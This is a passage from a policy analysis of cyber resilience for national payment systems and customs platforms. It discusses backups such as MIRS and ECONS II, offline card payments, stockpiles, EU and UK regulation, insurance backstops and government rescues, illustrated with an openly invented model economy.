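Swift's *Market Infrastructure Resiliency Service (MIRS)* puts the time to rebuild banks' balances at under 2½ hours. The rebuild doesn't copy data directly from the main system, so a false balance there doesn't automatically appear in MIRS, as it would in an identical standby. Banks also have to compare the rebuilt balances with the ones they expect. A fraudulent payment that came from a bank's own computers could still look genuine to both systems.

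The 2½ hours doesn't include the time the Bank spends deciding whether to switch. It prefers to repair the main system if it can do so by the end of the day, which it can extend to 8 p.m. It calls some of the choices "finely balanced". For instance, payments for house purchases normally settle by 2 p.m., so a switch at noon might come too late for them.

The Bank's settlement system had a long outage in October 2014, seven months after Swift launched MIRS. The independent review showed that the Bank needed to think further about its contingency solutions, according to Mondo Visione's *Bank of England publishes independent review of RTGS outage* (2015). So having a third option was not enough. The Bank had by then settled nine compensation claims for a total of about £4,060. That total covers only people who claimed, so it is a poor guide to what the outage cost the country.

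Swift's *MIRS* presents the service as a low-cost alternative to building a third platform. Part of the saving comes from sharing the service among several central banks, which then all depend on the same component. A flaw in MIRS would weaken the final backup in several countries at once, and MIRS offers little protection against a failure at Swift itself. A flaw in the backup matters less than one in a main system, because it does harm only if the main system fails at the same time.

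The Eurosystem, the euro area's central banks, opened its contingency system, ECONS II, during the February 2025 outage. It had also used ECONS II in an earlier incident, when a full disk cut the connection between banks' computers and T2. Staff didn't know at first that banks could still enter payments into T2 by hand. The ECB (2024) later concluded that ECONS II is not complicated to activate, and that central banks can open it as a precaution while they look for the fault. This would address the delay in the table above, because central banks could start the backup without first giving up on the main system.

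A backup that runs different software protects less as attackers get better. Suppose an attack has one chance in 100 of stopping the main system and the same, independent chance of stopping the backup. Both then fail one time in 10,000, so the backup makes a total failure 100 times rarer. If AI raises each chance to one in ten, both fail one time in 100, and the backup makes a total failure only ten times rarer. The backup is still worth having, and an operator can reduce the chance of a total failure by keeping it off the network until it is needed.

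### A second provider or route

Splitting a national system between two providers does little to reduce the risk of very large losses if neither can take over the other's work. If the invented economy divides its customs traffic equally between two independent platforms, each failing as often as the old one did, it has twice as many outages, each costing half as much. The chance of a loss above $1 billion falls only from 0.55% to 0.48%, and with a tail exponent of 1.0 it wouldn't fall at all.

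If each platform has enough spare capacity to absorb half of the other's traffic, the chance falls to 0.21%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the spare capacity, which looks wasteful in a normal year.

When a port is disrupted, other ports have often handled its traffic. Wei, Chen and Rose (2019) give several examples in *Evaluating the Role of Resilience in Reducing Economic Losses from Disasters*. After the 1995 earthquake, imports through Kobe fell by more than 75%, and other Japanese ports handled most of the lost traffic. When Hurricane Sandy closed the Port of New York and New Jersey for nearly a week in 2012, more than 25,000 containers, about 40% of a week's traffic, went to other ports. More than 90% of ships changed course after Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

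In all of these cases, customs could still clear the cargo at the other port, which it couldn't do in a national customs outage. Which systems are duplicated matters more than how many duplicates there are, and the single-point system usually has no second provider.

Payment operators can duplicate their network connections. Interac's redundant circuits all depended on Rogers, so they failed together in 2022. The ECB plans to let the most important T2 participants connect through two network providers. This would avoid a shared failure like Interac's as long as the providers don't share cables or equipment, but it wouldn't help if T2 itself stopped.

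### Paper forms and offline cards

Costa Rica's paper import form is the clearest example of a manual fallback that came too late, ten days after the attack. The queue in the port example gives an idea of the effect of that delay. Suppose the port's system, which can handle 1,000 containers a day, stops for 30 days while 900 containers keep arriving daily, and a paper fallback can handle 400 a day.

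| Fallback | Waiting when the system returns | Total delay (container-days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27,000 | 4.1 million |
| Starts on day 11 | 19,000 | 2.1 million |
| Ready on day 1 | 15,000 | 1.35 million |

The late fallback still avoids nearly half of the delay. Printing the forms and training the officers beforehand avoids another fifth and costs very little. Processing 400 forms a day on paper is the hard part, and a customs office that can process only a few dozen will barely shorten the queue.

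Card payments can have an electronic fallback, the offline payment, in which the shop's terminal checks the card's chip, stores the payment and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. The customer may turn out not to have the money, so banks limit offline spending on each card, and someone has to bear the unpaid debts.

The Nordic countries have gone further than most in providing backup ways to pay, partly because their shoppers use so little cash. Norway's national card scheme, BankAxept, has a backup that lets shops accept cards when the network fails. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, set 1 July 2026 as the date by which people should be able to pay offline by card for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel. Swedish civil-defence authorities also advise households to keep enough cash at home for at least a week.

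In the invented economy, a five-day card outage cost $90 million of value added. If cards still worked offline for essentials that make up 60% of card sales, the loss would fall to $36 million. Shops would accept $300 million of payments without checking with the bank. If 1% of that went unpaid, banks or shops would lose $3 million to their customers, a transfer that would hardly change GDP.

Offline card payments still depend on terminals, so an attack that stopped the terminals' software would stop them too. A long outage would also use up the cards' offline limits. If the interbank system had stopped as well, wages would not arrive, and banks would eventually have to collect offline payments from empty accounts. Cash avoids these problems as long as people have enough of it.

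### Stocks and cash held by users

Stocks and cash are the only form of redundancy here that needs no decision during the attack. A factory with ten days' stock of compressors keeps working for ten days even if the customs office fails to switch to paper forms. Its customers and other suppliers keep working too, so stocks reduce both the direct loss and m, the spread of losses to other firms.

Stockpiles are expensive if everyone holds extra stocks of every import. Ten days of the invented economy's imports are worth $800 million. By the rule of thumb for ports, holding stock costs 25% of its value a year, so holding those imports would cost $200 million a year, nearly five times the average annual cost of all outages to the economy. Holding ten extra days of only the 2% of imports whose absence would stop the most production would cost $4 million a year.

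Cash is much cheaper to hold. At an interest rate of 4%, a household that keeps $200 at home gives up $8 a year. The study of American disasters suggests that cash helps people keep buying during an outage.

Ordinary stocks and the cash in people's wallets do little to limit the largest losses directly, because an outage that threatens to cost $1 billion lasts long after they run out. They do provide time, which is valuable mainly if someone uses it to rebuild the system.

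### Measures that limit the loss from a closed seaport

Wei and colleagues tried to measure how much each of several responses would save. In their scenario, a tsunami closes the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach completely, and the ports then recover steadily over a year. That stops half a year's trade, about $159 billion of imports and $39 billion of exports.

In an input-output model in which nobody adapts, the loss was $569 billion, or 4.6% of US GDP. Measures were then added one at a time in a CGE model, in which prices adjust, to estimate what share of the loss each would avoid.

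| Measure | Share of loss avoided, United States | Share avoided, Los Angeles area |
|---|---|---|
| Switching inputs, import sources and places of production | 97% | 92% |
| Using stocks | 54% | 12% |
| Sending ships to other ports | 50% | 41% |
| Making up production later | 33% | 33% |
| Selling blocked exports at home | 19% | 12% |
| Using less of scarce imports | 4% | 1% |
| All of them together | 99.5% | 97% |

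With every measure in place, the loss falls to $2.8 billion. The shares add up to far more than 100% because each is measured against the full loss. If stocks have already prevented half of it, rerouting can prevent only part of the other half.

Several of the numbers in the table are close to being assumptions, which makes it less reliable as a ranking of what to buy than it looks. Wei and colleagues assumed that rerouting would remove half of the direct impact, after looking at the earlier disasters and allowing for the cost of longer journeys, and in their model it avoided 50% of the loss. They also assumed that firms could use 2% less of a scarce import. For production made up later, they halved the US disaster agency's maximum figures and then reduced them every three months as customers found other suppliers.

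The ranking also depends on how long the closure lasts. In an earlier study of a 90-day closure of two Texas ports, making up production later and rerouting ships were the most effective measures. In the year-long scenario, stocks were more effective than both. Small countries may face the same problem as Los Angeles, where the figure for stocks was low because the area near the port had much less stock relative to its missing imports than the rest of the country did.

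The 97% in the first row is the difference between two models, so I would not read it as a measure of substitution alone. Each dollar of stopped trade lowers GDP by almost three dollars in the model where firms cannot substitute at all, and by about eight cents in the one where they can switch to almost anything. The true saving is probably smaller than 97%, since the two kinds of model tend to err in opposite directions.

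Wei and colleagues tested part of this by making it 40% harder to switch between sources of goods, the largest increase at which the model could still find a solution. The loss rose by 74% in the Los Angeles area and slightly more than doubled in the rest of California. They also acknowledge that the model moves workers between jobs too easily, since a docker can't immediately start work in most other industries. Even if the national loss doubled too, substitution would still avoid about 94% of the $569 billion and stay at the top of the table. But the remaining loss, which is what matters to a government preparing for the worst, would be twice as large.

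Firms could not reroute goods during a customs outage. If the other five measures in the table's lower rows were independent, they would together avoid about 88% of the loss with rerouting but 76% without it, so the remaining loss would double. Much of the substitution in the first row would also be unavailable, because it relies on goods arriving some other way. Egan and colleagues note that researchers have done little analysis of simultaneous disruptions, which would leave firms without most of these measures.

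### The case against redundancy

The simplest objection is cost. If fast restoration removed only the losses above $1 billion, it would save the invented economy an average of $10 million a year. If the backup, offline copies and drills cost $30 million a year, the country would pay three times what it saved on average. People accept similar terms when they insure their houses, but a finance minister could reasonably answer that the same money might prevent more attacks or build a hospital.

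Simple backups also tend to be more complex than they sound. The July 2026 edition of 4CB's *Enhanced Contingency Solution (ECONS II) User Detailed Functional Specifications* (2026), from the four central banks that run the euro system, is 127 pages long. Somebody has to update a backup whenever the main system changes, and an outdated backup may be more dangerous than none, because people make plans that rely on it.

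Every standby site, extra supplier and emergency account also gives attackers another way in. In the invented economy, this would outweigh the benefits only if it made successful attacks much more common. If a backup halved every loss, successful attacks would have to become 2.3 times as common before the chance of a loss above $1 billion returned to 0.55%. With restoration that fails one time in ten, they would have to become ten times as common. An entry point that leads to the backup itself is a greater danger, because an intruder who can delete the copies makes restoration more likely to fail in the outages where it is needed.

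Lack of practice may be the most serious objection to backups, because it applies even to one that is cheap and secure. Dockworkers kept Nagoya's ships moving because they remembered how to work on paper, but those workers will retire. In October 2020, the euro area's contingency system was ready, but nobody used it because of an incorrect message.

The Eurosystem has responded by practising with real payments. It had scheduled a live trial of ECONS II for 12 March 2025, but the February outage happened two weeks before it. For the trial on 11 March 2026, the ECB required critical participants to take part and planned to settle real payments from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. while T2 operated as usual.

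Practicing a switch between regions carries some risk. In October 2025, the Eurosystem moved its new collateral system from one region to the other, a routine rotation that keeps both in use. The ECB reports that the system's most critical incidents of the year followed over two days, delaying updates to T2 on how much each bank can borrow. An operator that never rotated would have avoided these incidents but would have discovered the same faults during a real emergency.

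## Who requires redundancy and who pays for it

The operator of a single-point national system pays for its spare capacity, but other people would bear most of the losses that capacity prevents. Operators therefore tend to buy less redundancy than the country needs. Governments can require more of it, pay for it, or cover the losses afterwards.

### A backup the operator won't buy

Suppose a private company runs the customs platform in the invented economy and keeps the $40 million in yearly fees. Once every ten years, an attack stops the platform for 30 days. The country loses $4.8 million a day, the same rate as in the five-day outage. A backup costing $5 million a year would shorten the outage to 5 days.

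| | Country | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a 30-day outage | $144m | $3.3m in fees |
| Loss from a 5-day outage | $24m | $0.5m in fees |
| Average yearly saving from the backup | $12m | $0.27m |
| Yearly cost of the backup | $5m | $5m |
| Net gain per year | $7m | −$4.7m |

Each dollar spent on the backup saves the country $2.40 and the operator about 5 cents. The operator may save even less, because traders who wait for the platform to reopen will pay their fees then.

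Compensation claims rarely close such a gap, as the Bank of England's small payouts after its 2014 outage suggest.

The government could instead charge the operator for each day of outage. The backup would pay for itself if the charge were about $1.9 million a day, but a 30-day outage would then cost the operator $57 million, more than a year's fees. That could bankrupt the only company that knows how to run the platform.

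A simpler solution is to require the backup and let the operator raise its fees. The platform clears about 730,000 containers a year, so the backup would add roughly $7 to the cost of each. But an operator forced to buy a backup has a reason to choose the cheapest one that passes inspection, so the requirement's effectiveness depends on how well the inspection tests the backup.

### The two-hour target

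The clearest recovery requirement applies to financial market infrastructures, such as large payment systems and the systems that settle securities trades. International guidance from 2016 asks operators to design and test their systems so that critical operations can safely resume within two hours of a disruption. Operators should also be able to complete settlement by the end of the day of the disruption, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers.

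The target applies to the design of a system, but actual outages can last much longer, as T2's did in February 2025. BIS (2022) reported on 37 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions and found that, as of February 2021, a small number of them had no response and recovery plans designed to meet the target.

Restarting quickly can also be dangerous if the records might be false, so the word "safely" gives operators a reason to wait. The guidance encourages them to arrange for trusted partners to help recover uncorrupted data, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Cyber resilience guidance for financial market infrastructures* (2016).

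CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026) is a voluntary and more practical follow-up to the guidance from the same two international bodies. It covers when a restart is safe and how to disconnect and reconnect a bank or supplier that has been attacked.

For the largest losses, the two-hour limit matters less than what the test includes. An operator could pass every year by switching to an identical second site, even though that gives no protection against false data.

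### What EU law demands

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers, report serious incidents and test their systems. When they restore data from a backup, they must use machines separate from the ones the data came from, which makes it harder for an intruder to reach both.

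DORA also lets supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Supervisors have designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The registers should reveal which suppliers many banks share, but the ESRB warns that they may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and widely used open-source software. Some firms don't have to keep a register.

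The NIS2 directive covers more of the economy, including ports and the companies that operate equipment in them. It requires backups, disaster recovery plans and crisis management, but sets no recovery time. Organisations must give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

Under NIS2, the maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even if the customs operator in the example paid a €10 million fine after every long outage, the fines would average about $1.1 million a year, far less than the $5 million cost of the backup. The directive would therefore have to work mainly through inspections and orders to fix what inspectors find.

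### British law in late 2026

Britain's regime for critical third parties resembles DORA's oversight of suppliers. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It designated four cloud providers from 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported five more designations in November.

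A designated supplier must meet eight requirements, including mapping what its services depend on, managing risks in its own supply chain and planning for incidents. It must assess itself within three months and then every year, test whether it could keep operating in severe but plausible scenarios, and rehearse its incident plan with some of its customers.

In the consultation on these rules, suppliers wanted to keep compliance costs down, while the financial firms that depend on them wanted more accountability, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024). Each supplier has to set the maximum disruption it considers tolerable, but the regulators dropped a proposal that it should take its customers' tolerance into account. A supplier's limit may therefore suit its own costs better than its customers' needs, unless the regulators challenge it.

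British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing these suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If the suppliers pay, they will probably pass some of the cost on to banks, and banks to their customers.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend Britain's existing cybersecurity regulations, which already cover the largest ports, to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), regulated organisations would have to report incidents on the same 24-hour and 72-hour schedule as NIS2. They would also have to report significant security incidents that had not yet disrupted any service.

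That last requirement could improve estimates of r, the number of successful attacks per year, because outages reveal only the attacks that did visible damage. The Bank of England's banking supervisor, the PRA, says in *PS7/26* that new reporting rules for financial firms should also help identify shared points of failure.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026, with the House of Lords due to consider the latest amendments on 7 December. In October, the government added a provision for learning from AI-related incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. But much of the detail will come in later regulations, and ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) did not expect the law to have much practical effect until around 2028.

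### When the government is the operator

Most of these rules protect finance better than trade:

| Rule | Ports | Customs platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour target | No | No |
| DORA | No | No |
| NIS2 | Yes | Usually, as part of central government |
| UK critical third parties | No | No |
| UK cybersecurity regulations and the bill | Largest ports | Not directly |

NIS2 exempts public bodies that work mainly in law enforcement or security, so its coverage of customs may depend on how a country classifies its customs service. The British bill, as introduced in November 2025, did not regulate central government departments, which have a separate government action plan. The bill could still affect a customs platform indirectly, for example by regulating a private data centre that hosts it.

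Even where the law covers a government platform, one part of the government has to enforce it against another. A fine moves public money from one budget to another, and NIS2 lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies. Closing the platform as a punishment would cause the outage the rule was meant to prevent. Central banks have a similar conflict, since the ECB oversees T2 and also helps run it.

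A government can reduce this conflict by having an independent auditor run the rebuild drills and publish the recovery time. The auditor could leave out the weaknesses, since full results might help attackers. Traders and parliament would then know before an attack whether the platform takes two days or two months to rebuild.

### Faster work under existing rules

Financial authorities reacted to the frontier models of 2026 mostly by asking firms to do familiar things faster. Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, reviewed responses from 11 jurisdictions for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of BIS that supports financial supervisors. They found authorities reinforcing existing rules rather than writing new ones for AI:

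- The ECB asked banks to look for even minor vulnerabilities with the AI tools they already had, and to prepare for severe disruption.
- Germany's supervisor set up a division for short, targeted inspections and called for faster patching, the installation of software fixes.
- Hong Kong's monetary authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would come at machine speed and scale. It is also developing a new test of how well they respond and recover.
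- Singapore, Japan and Hong Kong brought public authorities and private firms together to share information about threats.

A British industry group expects the time allowed for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes hours. Crisanto and colleagues also cite the Institute of International Finance, a banking trade group, which argues that regulators should accept more planned downtime. This would remove the incentive an operator has to postpone an urgent fix when its availability target counts a one-hour closure for that fix as a failure.

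The case for keeping the existing rules is that many firms don't yet follow them, and a new rule would do little for a firm that hasn't installed the fixes already available. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of critical ones in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite.

The same figures also give reason to doubt that asking for more speed will be enough, since performance was getting worse before the most capable models appeared. The ESRB is more pessimistic and says no fully effective framework currently exists for reducing the risk. Its note describes how firms assess each serious flaw individually, a process that many flaws at once could overwhelm. Financial rules also require careful testing before a change, which slows urgent fixes.

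The two views are partly compatible. Crisanto and colleagues mostly describe what each firm should do, while the ESRB worries about problems firms can't solve alone. A bank can patch its own servers within hours and still lose service because a supplier it shares with every other bank takes a week to do the same. Only the supplier can fix that, so the ESRB wants AI developers, software makers and public authorities to coordinate.

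### Who gets the restricted models

The best models can help defenders find flaws faster, but developers restrict some of these models because attackers could use them too. By June 2026, Anthropic had expanded its restricted programme, Project Glasswing, to around 150 organisations, including Swift and the New York Stock Exchange, in more than 15 countries. OpenAI checks the identity of security professionals and places fewer restrictions on those it trusts.

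On 12 June, a US export control directive led Anthropic to disable foreign users' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was concerned that users could get around a safeguard and use Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. According to the ESRB, Anthropic suspended access for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the control on 1 July after Anthropic added a new safeguard.

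The interruption lasted 19 days. If ten critical flaws a year affect a customs platform, as in the earlier illustration, only about one would appear for every two interruptions of that length. The direct harm was therefore probably small, although a defender partway through searching old code would have lost more.

A longer restriction could be much worse. If it outlasted the lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, attackers could download a model as capable as the one foreign defenders had lost access to. The defenders could download it too, but they would no longer have a head start.

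Australia's banking supervisor calls this dependence a "sovereign access" risk. The ESRB notes that access programmes had not reached every EU country even before the export control, and that EU institutions can't assume they will get early access to future models. Smaller countries are in a weaker position. Costa Rica and South Africa are not among the 14 countries that Crisanto and colleagues name as having joined the expanded Anthropic programme.

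### Insurance with a government backstop

Insurance could in principle make operators and their customers pay for risk in advance, with lower premiums for those with good backups. But it works poorly for the largest losses, because one attack can produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

In the invented economy, the part of each loss above $1 billion averages $10 million a year. But insurers would need access to another $9 billion to cover losses up to $10 billion instead of $1 billion. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cover would cost $450 million a year, 45 times the average claim. Real insurers need less capital because they spread risks across countries, but a flaw in widely used software can hit many countries at once.

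Under a backstop, the government promises to pay insured losses above a certain amount. It can borrow after the disaster instead of holding money beforehand, so it could charge a premium closer to the $10 million average. The promise is less reliable in a small country. A $10 billion loss is a tenth of the invented economy's GDP, and the government would have to borrow while its trade or payments were stopped.

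The usual model for a government backstop for cyber losses is the US terrorism insurance programme created after the September 11 attacks. The government pays 80% of insured losses above each insurer's deductible, up to a national limit of $100 billion. A cyberattack qualifies only if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism. The Treasury asked for views on a broader response to catastrophic cyberattacks in 2022, and the government promised to explore a backstop in its 2023 national cybersecurity strategy.

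Britain's terrorism reinsurance pool, Pool Re, has covered cyberterrorism since 2018, but only when it causes physical damage. An attack that stopped a customs platform without causing such damage would not qualify. Private insurance may not cover it either. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function.

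A backstop also pays only people who bought insurance. The local box maker who lost orders in the customs outage probably has no policy that covers someone else's computer failure. Backstops therefore mainly help insurers offer more cover, and would leave much of the indirect loss with those who suffered it.

### Rescue after the event

When insurance falls short, governments may have to improvise. During the shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan, to be repaid over five years, so that the company could support its suppliers. The guarantee's expected cost is much less than £1.5 billion, because the government pays only if JLR defaults. If the chance of default were 3% and the lender could recover half of the loan, the expected cost would be £22.5 million, before subtracting any fee JLR pays.

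The main objection to government rescues is that firms will prepare less if they expect one. A carmaker that keeps a large cash reserve for emergencies gives up the return that money could have earned elsewhere, while a competitor without a reserve gets a government guarantee. Suppliers may also keep less cash if they think the government will always save their largest customer.

The reply is that this guarantee left JLR with most of its incentive to prepare, because JLR bore more than half of the estimated £1.9 billion cost and the loan didn't refund any of it. On the assumptions above, the subsidy was worth about 2% of JLR's loss. Refusing help would also have punished suppliers that had no control over JLR's security. After NotPetya, customers of the affected companies coped partly by borrowing, and a guarantee can keep credit available when banks become nervous about lending.

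The objection is stronger for a single-point system. A country can survive the loss of a carmaker, but it can't let its only settlement system close, and the operator knows this. The government can't credibly threaten to withhold a rescue, so it has to make sure the preparation is done beforehand.

Voluntary promises are a weak way to do that. In July 2026 the British government launched a Cyber Resilience Pledge with 60 signatories and no means of enforcement, according to SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026). JLR was not among them, which shows that the government had not made joining a condition of its help. It doesn't prove that JLR's security is poor.

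A government could attach conditions to its guarantees in advance, such as a lower fee for firms that had rebuilt their main systems in a drill within the past year. Threatening to charge other firms more would be more believable than threatening to refuse them help, because the government could charge the higher fee without letting their suppliers fail.
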